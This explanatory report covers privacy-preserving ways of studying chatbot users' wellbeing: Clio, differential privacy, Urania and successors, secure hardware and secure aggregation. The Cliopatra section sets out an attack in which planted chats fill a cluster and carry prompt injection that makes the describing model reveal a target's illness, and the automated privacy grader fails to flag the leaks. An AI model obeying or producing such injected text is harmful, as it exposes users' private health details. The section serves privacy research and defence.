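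The study focused on ChatGPT's voice mode. Each day OpenAI added that day's 1,000 heaviest voice users to a group, and it kept analysing their voice conversations from then on. Among roughly 6,000 users in this group who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this difference.

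Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each user's conversations that triggered each classifier, then fitted a straight line to the results to look for change. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed more and more emotional signs. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives caused the increase.

The researchers describe the analysis as privacy-preserving because no person read the chats and the study stored only the classifiers' labels. But OpenAI attached those labels to internal user identifiers, so for the length of the study it held a dated record of how emotionally each of several thousand people talked to ChatGPT. The researchers said that they did not connect the identifiers to any other account data, apart from survey answers. That separation limits the harm, but the record is still a profile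 under the definition used here.

A study of growing dependence has to link each user's chats, but OpenAI could have weakened the link by replacing each identifier with a random code. After calculating the slopes, it could have deleted the codes and daily labels and kept only the distribution of slopes.

The survey provided a partial check on the classifiers. Among about 400 heavy users who answered it, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often.

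Asking for volunteers avoids the problem. In the second half of the study, 981 people agreed to let researchers analyse their individual data while they used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who used it most reported becoming more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less. Participants chose how long to use it beyond a daily minimum, so this does not show that the extra use caused the changes. Volunteers may also differ from the users a provider is most worried about.

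### Opening the tool to outside researchers

Until 2026, only Anthropic's staff chose what to study with Clio. That August, Anthropic (2026) published the results of a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received cluster descriptions and counts from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the chats. Anthropic could object to a finding on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because the finding was embarrassing.

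The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm. They pushed back more when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

This may mean that a warmer chatbot makes people happier, or equally that cheerful users draw warmer replies. Claude also judged both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same transcript, so a friendly exchange could push both judgements up together. The group had not finished its write-up when Anthropic announced these results, and a full analysis may address some of these problems.

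### Categories that nobody can check

Errors in a study like this are hard to catch because nobody can compare the categories with the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives unusually frank advice about it.

The model will answer a question even when a conversation contains no answer. Anthropic's hypothetical example is a question about each user's attitude to running. If a user had only asked for book recommendations, the model might report that they disliked running because they preferred sitting down. Similarly, a question about what distress each user shows could produce a report that wrongly describes many users as distressed. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first select relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

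Cluster names can also exaggerate problems. Clio's instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because the tool was partly meant to find misuse. Claude also tends to mention even minor problems when it assesses a conversation, and the cluster's name can then magnify them. For example, agreeing with a user might be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and differences in wording can split one topic across several clusters. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster. If someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and then says they feel hopeless, Clio could group the conversation only with others about spreadsheets. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something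 is, and clusters only to explore what each category contains.

Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it gave misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions, but an error that produced believable categories would be much harder to notice.

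Questions about users' emotions need particular caution because the accuracy figures in the original Clio paper came from questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing those figures to support judgements about users' emotional state. Researchers could measure accuracy on emotional questions by adding invented conversations with known answers to the real sample. If 500 of these described loneliness and only 300 were grouped under loneliness, the researchers would know they were missing roughly 40% of such conversations, without reading anyone's chats. Invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, so the provider should also test the question on conversations from people who have agreed to let researchers read them.

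### How Cliopatra extracted an illness

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio for accidental leaks of private information, while *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could cause them. The researchers attacked a local copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's live system. Each of 100 target chats described an invented person's age, gender, symptoms and illness, and the researchers placed it among 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the illness.

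The attacker can add conversations to the system by using the chatbot. They write a chat that resembles what the target probably wrote and submit it many times, stopping one short of the minimum cluster size. Clio then drops the cluster unless the target's chat also lands in it. The planted chats also use prompt injection, meaning they contain text that the models wrongly treat as instructions. This text leads the model that describes the cluster to mention the target's illness, which the attacker then looks for in the published description.

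Annamalai and colleagues tried this on copies of Clio built with four families of models. In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker named an illness only when a matching description contained one:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats for which the attacker named an illness | How often the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
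| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The 65% that the researchers emphasise therefore comes from a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a model Anthropic had not designed Clio's instructions for. The copy running on Claude is closer to the real system. For comparison, a language model that guessed the illness from age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time, but an attacker relying on such guesses would not know which were right.

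The attack also weakened as the sample grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it worked on 26% of targets in the Claude copy with 1,000 other chats, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Anthropic's published studies have used between 250,000 and several million conversations, so the rate might be lower still in those. But at 100,000 chats every answer the attack gave was still correct, and a low success rate does not reduce the harm to someone whose illness leaks.

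### Why several filters failed together

Adding filters works well when they fail independently. If three filters each miss one leak in ten, only one leak in a thousand should get past all of them. This calculation doesn't hold if an attacker writes text designed to pass every filter.

The first filter removed names but often left the illness. In the Claude copy, 49% of the summaries of target chats still mentioned it. The minimum cluster size was meant to ensure that each description covered many people, but the attacker had faked all but one of them. Ted writes in *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, that experts have known for decades that people can defeat such minimums by inserting their own records.

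Across the four copies, the attacker correctly extracted an illness from 163 clusters. In the final audit, the grading model flagged none of their descriptions and gave more than half of them the top privacy grade. The reasons it gave were that the descriptions contained no names or addresses, that age and gender were common information, and that the illnesses were generic.

That reasoning holds for a stranger, because a description of an 18-year-old man with meningitis could fit many people. But a neighbour who already knew his age and some of his symptoms could learn from it what was wrong with him. The grader's 98% score in Anthropic's tests offers little reassurance here, because the private details in those tests included things like names, addresses and financial information. Whether a description is private depends on what the reader already knows, which a model cannot determine from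 the description alone.

### The audit and the argument over it

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It then commissioned a privacy audit of the outside researchers' data. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify someone from the cluster descriptions and identified no one. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source tool, because the description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording.

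Anthropic had considered planted chats in its threat model, the document that sets out which attacks the system should withstand, and judged them impractical. The attacker would not know the researchers' question or the dates of the sample. The planted chats would have to be picked in the random sample, form a large enough cluster, and get past the automated audit and the staff who read every description before release.

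Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considered outsiders who plant chats and dishonest researchers who manipulate a study's design, but not someone who does both. A researcher, or a friend of one, could know the study's question in advance. Annamalai and colleagues also note that malicious users already send chatbots very large numbers of automated messages. Human review may not help much, because a disguised version of the attack worked almost as often as the original. It made the Claude copy's descriptions look like ordinary requests for help with a paper.

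They are right that the audit does not address their attack, because the Imperial team examined finished descriptions and could not plant anything. The audit's result is still good evidence that these clusters do not expose people by accident, which is a more common danger than a deliberate attack.

But sampling protects a particular victim better than the argument about attackers suggests. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 100. An attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to submit about 4,900, which automated accounts could do. The target's own chat would still have only a 1% chance of being sampled, and the attacker couldn't raise that chance. Someone who attacked 100 people at once would expect one of them to be sampled, so sampling protects an individual much more than it protects users as a whole.

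Ted concedes in the post that Clio may not need a mathematical guarantee, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That argument weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic published the outside researchers' clusters. Urania, a system with such a guarantee, resisted the attack much better but was somewhat less useful.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially. This should help, because if the minimum were 1,000 and the model still read only 50 summaries from each cluster, the target's summary would usually have no more than a 5% chance of being among them. But less common kinds of distress would become invisible. In a sample of 100,000 chats, a minimum of 50 hides anything that occurs in fewer than 0.05% of them, and a minimum of 1,000 hides anything below 1%. Companionship and roleplay, at less than 0.5% of Claude conversations, would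 fall below the 1% threshold. The provider would then have to analyse a much larger sample, or decide in advance what to look for and count it.

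## Publishing counts with differential privacy

An exact count can expose someone even though it contains no names. If a provider publishes weekly counts of the pupils its detector flags at a school, and the count falls from 2 to 1 just after a pupil moves away, classmates could guess that this pupil was one of the two. Hiding small counts doesn't solve the problem, because a fall from 1,500 to 1,499 reveals just as much to someone who knows that only one person left.

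Differential privacy adds random noise to the published figure. Unlike a minimum cluster size, it sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person from the result.

### The guarantee

Imagine two versions of the provider's data, D and D′, which are identical except for what one person wrote. A program M analyses the data and publishes a result that depends partly on chance. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

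P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance, δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. The allowance covers very unlikely results whose likelihood rises by more than this factor, so providers should keep δ tiny, for instance one in a million.

The limit holds whatever an observer already knows. If a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a user is at risk, a count published with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can raise that to 73% at most. If the neighbour starts from 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for users in general, the count can raise that to 0.41% at most. The same limits apply even if an attacker has written every other conversation in the data, so planting chats, as in the Cliopatra attack on Clio, does not weaken them.

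Differential privacy does not stop people from applying general findings to individuals. If a report shows that people who chat at four in the morning are often in crisis, a neighbour may draw conclusions about someone whose light is always on at that hour. The neighbour could draw the same conclusions even if that person had never used the chatbot.

### Adding noise to a weekly count

The usual way to publish a count is the Laplace mechanism. The provider first works out the sensitivity of the count, meaning the most that one person can change it. (This has nothing to do with the sensitivity of a detector.) If each user counts at most once, the sensitivity is 1. The provider then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at x is

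(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), with b = sensitivity/ε.

This curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls equally on both sides. If one person's data moves the true count by 1, the curve shifts by 1, and its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε. The mechanism therefore satisfies the definition with δ = 0. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b.

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. With ε = 1, the noise added to the count of flagged users has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published figure is within 3 of the exact count 95% of the time. The detector's errors matter far more. With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 11,335 users instead of 1,500, so an exact count of flagged users would be just as misleading as a noisy one.

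In a school of 800, the expected count is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the count. A school with nobody at risk would get a published figure above 1 about 18% of the time, and a school with two pupils at risk would get a figure below 1 equally often. Better engineering could not remove this error, because a figure that reliably distinguished no pupils at risk from one would reveal that pupil's status to anyone who knew the status of all the others.

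### Protecting a conversation or a person

Many systems use a weaker definition, in which D and D′ differ by only one conversation. This gives less protection to people who come back many times, as people in distress may. If the provider counts flagged conversations and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1, each conversation gets ε = 1. Someone with 20 flagged conversations that week gets only ε = 20 for all of them together, because removing them would lower the count by 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, that guarantee offers no real protection.

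The provider can protect all of a user's conversations together by counting each user once or capping how many conversations each user contributes. A cap of five would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7, which is still negligible compared with a count in the thousands.

Repeated publication causes the same problem, since someone who is at risk for months may appear in every weekly count. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls regular publication from a stream of new data "continual release", and notes that the guarantee can cover either one event or one user. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for calculating total privacy loss, the ε values of separate releases are added together. Fifty-two weekly counts at ε = 1 could therefore bring one user's total to ε = 52 over a year.

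To keep the year's total at 1, the provider has to give each week 1/52. The standard deviation of the noise then rises to about 74:

| What the provider publishes, with a total ε of 1 | Expected count | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise compared with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, a million users | 1,500 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| One week, a school of 800 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 118% |
| Each of 52 weeks, a million users | 1,500 | 74 | 5% |
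| Each of 52 weeks, a school of 800 | 1.2 | 74 | About 60 times the count |

An error of 5% is good enough to follow a long-term trend, but it can hide a sudden change. If a new model raised the weekly number from 1,500 to 1,600, the provider could not detect the rise by comparing one week before the change with one week after, because the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 104. Comparing the average of the 26 weeks before with the average of the 26 weeks after would reduce that standard deviation to about 20, and the rise would probably be detectable.

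Basic composition overestimates the privacy loss if the provider accepts a small δ. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) worked out exactly how much privacy can be lost through repeated releases. Even an older formula that they quote, which is looser than their own, would cut the weekly noise from 74 to about 56 with δ at one in a million.

Extra questions also use up the privacy budget. If the provider published ten wellbeing measures every week and one user could appear in all of them, the noise under basic composition would rise to about 735, nearly half of the 1,500. Splitting a single count by age group uses no extra budget, because each user falls into only one group.

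Whether a count is private therefore depends on ε, δ, what one unit of data is, and how long the privacy budget has to last. Outsiders can't evaluate a provider's privacy claim if it leaves out any of these four details. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* aims to help organisations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.

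### How Urania describes conversations

A provider can count only what it has thought of in advance. To discover other topics, researchers at Google built Urania, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers, as in Clio.
2. A private version of k-means finds the centres of the clusters, with enough noise that one conversation has little influence on them. The software then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
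3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that seem too small. From a sample of the conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
4. A language model writes a title and description for the cluster from these keywords alone.

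The fixed list matters because a single rare word can identify someone. The researchers took one version of the list from public chats and built others from the private conversations using partition selection, which keeps a word only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each conversation contributes one word, ε is 1 and δ is one in a million. The method's formula gives a threshold of 14. If a word comes from only one conversation, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, which δ allows for. A word from 20 conversations almost always passes.

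Liu and colleagues prove that if the clustering uses ε_c and δ_c, the cluster sizes use ε_size and the keyword counts use ε_hist, the whole process is (ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, δ_c)-differentially private. The three ε budgets add by basic composition. The keyword counts for all the clusters use ε_hist only once, because each conversation belongs to only one cluster.

Writing the descriptions causes no further privacy loss, because the model works only from results that are already differentially private. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that prompt injection therefore cannot make this model reveal a conversation. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania, they gave it a keyword list that included every illness in their test chats, so its resistance was not simply due to missing keywords.

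### What the privacy costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. Urania covered 72% of the topics and produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting, but covered only 8% and produced about 300 clusters at the strongest. Even the strongest setting gave a fairly weak privacy guarantee, with a total ε of 4, or 5 including the budget for building the keyword list.

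The losses may also be uneven. Between the two weakest settings, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. The researchers suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. If it leaves out unusual ones, conversations about suicide could disappear well before common ones such as requests for recipes.

A language model preferred Urania's summaries to those of the simplified Clio in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords make the summaries more concise. But when the model graded the summaries separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may not be on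 the keyword list. A provider interested in wellbeing could, without reducing users' privacy, ask clinicians to write a public list that includes terms for suicide, self-harm and loneliness.

The researchers also tried to detect whether one sensitive health conversation was present among 100 invented ones. They measured the attack by its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The AUC was 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection, but with only 200 runs the gap could easily be due to chance, and the attack barely worked on either system. The case for Urania therefore depends on its privacy proof, which guarantees little unless ε is small. Urania ran with ε = 21, which in theory allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than a billion.

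Google has since used Urania with a much smaller privacy budget. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images. Nobody looked at an image or an individual prompt. The study produced roughly 800 clusters, and the researchers dropped any with fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution. A model also answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user wanted to change the background, and the researchers published only the percentages for groups of conversations.

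The statistics together used ε ≤ 0.04 with δ = 0, so one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps achieve such a low ε because most conversations may never enter the analysis. For instance, an analysis with ε = 1 on a secret random sample of one conversation in 50 gives each conversation a guarantee of about ε = 0.03.

Some of the clusters were still quite specific, including one about crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night, but noise prevented precise comparisons of how complex the language was in different categories. The unit of privacy was one conversation, so a user with 50 conversations could have a total ε of up to 2. That may be acceptable for low-stakes topics such as pictures of cats, but a provider should state the limit on ε per person when the conversations are about suicide.

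### Newer methods

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces Urania's clustering, which is Urania's weak point at small privacy budgets. It gives a language model a list of common keywords with noisy counts and asks it to propose topics, then has a model sort the conversations into them. With a tighter budget, the list has fewer keywords and the topics become broader. If the list is empty, the model guesses topics from general knowledge, so the inclusion of a topic doesn't prove that anyone discussed it.

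In tests with ε from 0.1 to 10, Calliope's descriptions made it easier to identify which cluster a text belonged to. Running Calliope on a million short texts cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania. Calliope still protects only single documents, and the researchers have not worked out how to keep adding new conversations without exhausting the privacy budget.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) is for analysts who know their questions in advance. A model turns the questions into attributes, such as the user's symptom and the assistant's advice. For each attribute, SHIP builds a tree of categories from the data and keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. Rare categories often miss the threshold, particularly because SHIP has to divide its privacy budget among all the attributes and tree levels. A model therefore uses general knowledge to suggest categories that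 are probably missing, and SHIP reclassifies the conversations that had lost their category.

SHIP then publishes a table of invented rows whose statistics approximate those of the real data. An analyst could use this table to estimate how often a chatbot suggested a helpline when users mentioned self-harm, a combination that Urania's separate clusters do not show. Further questions use no more of the privacy budget, because the analyst uses only the published table to answer them.

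At ε = 1, SHIP's table yielded correct answers to 63% of factual questions about a public set of chats, compared with 6% for Urania's output and 45% for the best alternative. Urania was not designed for such questions, so the comparison with it is lopsided. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key used three levels of categories, as SHIP does, which may have helped SHIP. At ε = 10, which adds less noise, SHIP scored 59%, so noise was probably not the main source of error.

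SHIP did badly on the order of topics within a conversation, because long sequences vary so much that few people share the same one. It would therefore be poor at measuring how often chats move from homework to loneliness to self-harm.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) proposes semantic plans, which may be the most suitable method for regular wellbeing statistics. The analyst chooses the concepts to count beforehand, using public or separate data. Each conversation has a total weight of at most 1, which the system can divide among several concepts. A chat about both a spreadsheet and hopelessness can therefore count towards both, unlike in Clio. Because the concepts are fixed, results can also be compared from month to month, unlike with Urania, whose clusters change.

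To protect each user's whole contribution, the system adds up the user's weights and, if the total exceeds a limit B, scales them all down to fit. It then adds Laplace noise with scale B/ε to every concept's total. Because B caps each user's total, adding more concepts does not require more noise for each one. However, the results no longer count people. With B = 1, a user whose weight is split evenly between loneliness and suicidal thoughts adds half a unit to each, and a hundred conversations about loneliness from one user add no more than one does. The method is therefore suitable for measuring how widespread a problem is, but it hides how heavily individuals depend on the chatbot.

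Razeghi tested user-level protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews with B = 1. When the system added noise to every concept and then selected the ten largest, those ten retained nearly all the weight of the true top ten. This is encouraging, but people write about despair differently from how they review products and restaurants.

In another test, Razeghi inserted a rare concept and found that it seldom reached the published list. If the provider released only the most common concepts, suicidal intent would probably seldom appear either. The provider could instead publish the noisy weight of every concept without weakening the privacy guarantee.

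A language model then turns the published figures into prose, and a checking program rejects any claim the figures don't support. This guards against invented findings, but it can't correct any errors the detector made when analyzing the conversations.

### Why an alert about one user cannot be private

All these methods work by making one person's data almost irrelevant to the result, but an alert is useful only if it depends heavily on what one person wrote.

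Suppose that a provider's staff receive an alert about a particular user, and that the alert itself must be differentially private. Let D contain messages showing that the user is at risk, and let D′ contain harmless messages from the same user. If S is the event that staff receive the alert, its probability under D is the true-positive rate, and its probability under D′ is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

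true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Kairouz and colleagues show that this inequality and its counterpart for missed cases are together equivalent to differential privacy. The inequality therefore applies to every possible detector, even a perfect one whose output the provider adds noise to afterwards.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 1%, the system can flag at most 2.7% of at-risk users. Among a million users, it would find at most about 41 of the 1,500 at risk and falsely flag 9,985 others, so at most 0.4% of its alerts would be right. Raising the threshold would not help, because cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would also cut the maximum share of at-risk users it could find to 0.27%.

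Flagging more people doesn't make the design workable either. By the mirror inequality, a system with ε = 1 that catches 90% of users at risk must also flag at least 73% of everyone else. Catching 90% with a false-positive rate of 1% would take an ε of at least 4.5. An alert could then multiply the odds that a user is at risk by up to 90, which would make it useful but is the kind of disclosure a strong privacy guarantee is supposed to prevent.

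A provider that passes cases to reviewers, relatives or the police therefore cannot honestly describe those alerts as strongly differentially private. It can still limit the harm by asking for consent in advance, sending as little text as possible and deleting its copy.

The bound does not apply to a response that only the user sees. Differential privacy limits what other people can learn, and the user already knows what they wrote. A detector can therefore show a helpline banner to every at-risk user it identifies, without adding noise. A user who then calls the helpline or messages a friend has chosen to disclose their distress.

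This exception holds only if nobody else can see that the banner appeared. If the server logs the banner under the user's account, anyone who can read the log has in effect received an alert, and the bound applies to them.

A provider could combine a private banner with a noisy weekly count of the users who saw one. But to count each user only once, some part of the system has to store a record of who has already been counted until the week ends. On an ordinary server, that record would be a list of accounts flagged as at risk. Liu and colleagues caution, as do Cohen and colleagues, that their guarantees cover only the results a system publishes, not the data it collects to produce them. The noise would protect users from readers of the weekly figure, but not from an employee or a thief who opened the list.

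## Secure hardware and encrypted totals

Secure hardware can hide the weekly list of flagged accounts from the provider's staff, because it lets a program read data that its operator cannot. Secure aggregation instead adds up users' values while they are still encrypted.

### How a server proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor and its memory. The processor encrypts whatever the program inside writes to memory, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. AMD and Intel make server chips with this feature.

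Even with encryption, users can't tell which program the secure chip is running, and a provider could run one that copied every message to a log. To address this, the chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the exact firmware and software it has loaded, a process called attestation. If the provider publishes its source code, anyone can build the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the chip's. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* explains that Google moved to this approach because users of its earlier systems could not inspect how it combined their data.

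Key release ensures that only an approved program can read the data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how this works in Google's system:

1. The phone contacts a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. It checks the service's attestation and confirms that its software appears in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the data with a key from the service. It attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and sets limits such as the privacy budget, ε.
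3. The phone uploads the encrypted data to ordinary storage, where nobody can read it.
4. When a program requests the decryption key, the key service compares the program's attestation with the policy and refuses if they don't match.
5. An approved program decrypts the data inside its own TEE and releases only a total with noise added.

The access policy also has to be in the public log, so Google cannot secretly give one user a looser policy than everyone else. An operator might try to rerun an analysis after erasing the record of how much privacy budget it has used. The key service keeps that record in the same memory as the decryption keys, so erasing the record would destroy the keys too.

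Deletion is harder to guarantee. The keys have expiry times, but the service depends on a clock that Google controls. Phones stop uploading if the clock is badly wrong, which gives Google a reason to keep it accurate. Outsiders still can't verify that the data expires on time.

### What Google learns from Pixel Recorder

Google uses this system for Recorder, an app that records and transcribes speech on its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain that the app encrypts and uploads some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Inside the AMD hardware, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, sorts each transcript into a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software resets the model after each transcript so nothing carries over to the next. It then counts the topics and adds noise with ε =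 1, and Google receives only the noisy totals.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe this as a guarantee for each user, whereas Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. Both descriptions can be true if each phone uploads only once per analysis. Cheu and colleagues warn that protecting each user's whole week requires scheduling uploads carefully. They are building a version that groups a user's uploads by an ID hidden inside the encrypted data. A chatbot provider could use it to count each at-risk user once, without its staff being able to open the list of those users.

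A system that hides data in secure hardware still needs to add noise. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, the system adjusts itself to the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. A dishonest operator mixes Alice's encrypted upload with 82 fake uploads that contain one topic and 17 that contain two. If Alice's upload contains only a normal topic, the 83rd percentile is 1. If it also contains an embarrassing one, the percentile is 2, so the operator learns Alice's secret without decrypting anything. Google therefore adds noise to this calculation as well. The Cliopatra attack on Clio similarly surrounded one real chat with planted ones.

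The access policy fixes the amount of noise but not the question that the model answers about each transcript. Lagzdin and Ramage present this as an advantage because developers can change the question often, and even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal the model's answer about that user. They are right about identification, but someone who agreed to help improve a recording app can't tell from the policy whether the model is being used to detect business meetings or suicidal thoughts. A provider using such a system for wellbeing should publish the question, and preferably write it into the policy so that the key service enforces it.

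The model is also small, with 4 billion parameters, the same number as Menta, the phone-based detector that did badly on suicide risk. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reports that Google's production runs use ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Speed and memory limits make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, so Google is working on moving the analysis to specialised AI chips.

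### Protecting the chatbot as well as the statistics

Recorder's transcripts start on the phone, and Google can't read the copies that leave it. But a cloud chatbot's server needs the text to reply. If the chatbot runs on ordinary servers, analysing a copy of the conversation in a TEE protects only that copy, and the provider can still read the original. To prevent this, the provider has to run the chatbot itself in protected hardware.

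Since 2024, Apple has used Private Cloud Compute to answer requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request for servers whose software appears in a public log, and the servers delete the request after replying.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for Gemini models. It uses AMD's protected hardware and Google's own AI chips, which Google has hardened so that nobody can log in to them, even in an emergency. The system discards the user's data when the session ends. Relays run by other companies hide the user's network address. A separate server checks the device and issues an anonymous token, so the user's identity doesn't travel with the request.

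A risk detector could run there on a full-size model, which would remove the main weakness of detectors on phones. It could prompt a gentler reply or a helpline banner, then discard the conversation. But the same anonymity would make escalation very difficult, because Google couldn't link an alert to an account. Only the user's phone could alert a chosen contact.

When it launched in November 2025, Google's system was harder for outsiders to check than the one used for Recorder. Its servers verified each other's attestations against reference values that Google held internally. Google published fingerprints of the programs and had an outside auditor review the design, but it left independent inspection of the attestation evidence to a future release. Users therefore had to trust Google that its servers were running the software the auditor had reviewed.

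### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

Secure aggregation can keep individual values secret without special hardware. Suppose three phones each hold a 1 if they showed a helpline banner this week and a 0 if not. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 103 becomes 3 and −1 becomes 99.

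| Phone | Private value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 1 | +37 (shared with Ben), +58 (shared with Chloe) | 96 |
| Ben's | 0 | −37 (shared with Ana), +81 (shared with Chloe) | 44 |
| Chloe's | 1 | −58 (shared with Ana), −81 (shared with Ben) | 62 |

The three numbers add up to 202, which wraps around to 2, the correct total. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. Without knowing the masks, the server can't learn anything from Ana's 96, because a private value of 0 would have been just as likely to produce it.

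A total of 3 would still reveal that all three phones had shown the banner, so a real system needs many more users and some added noise.

Phones also lose their connection. If Chloe's phone never sent its number, the other two numbers would add up to 40 instead of 1, because the masks they shared with Chloe would not cancel. Earlier protocols corrected the total with further rounds of messages, so phones had to stay online for long periods.

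In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced a Google protocol in which each phone encrypts its value and sends it in a single message. Adding the encrypted values together also adds the original values and their keys, so the server gets an encrypted total that only the combined key can open. Small committees of users' phones hold hints that help unlock that total with noise included. Phones serve on these committees only occasionally, when available.

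The server adds the encrypted values inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Attestation shows that the TEE is running the published code. Encryption protects individual values if someone breaks the hardware, because an attacker inside the TEE should find only encrypted values and a noisy total.

The two layers may depend on each other more than this suggests. Google's protocol closely resembles *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), in which each phone also sends one message. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that Willow relies on an extra committee to verify that the server has added the values correctly. A paper on a competing protocol, announced by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), criticises Willow and another one-message protocol, *OPA* (2024), for lacking "input soundness", which would prevent the server from manipulating the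 encrypted inputs. If Google's version has the same gap, attestation probably covers it, but then a hardware flaw could weaken the cryptographic protection too.

Secure aggregation also can't analyze a conversation, because it only adds numbers. The detector has to run on the phone, which limits its size and speed.

### Measuring a detector without seeing what it caught

Google plans to use the new protocol to evaluate SafetyCore, the Android service that classifies unwanted content on the phone. Gascón and Raykova write that engineers will be able to measure the "true positive" rate of its models without seeing the content that triggered an alert. The phones will supply metadata about how effective the tools are. The announcement does not explain how anyone would know which alerts were correct.

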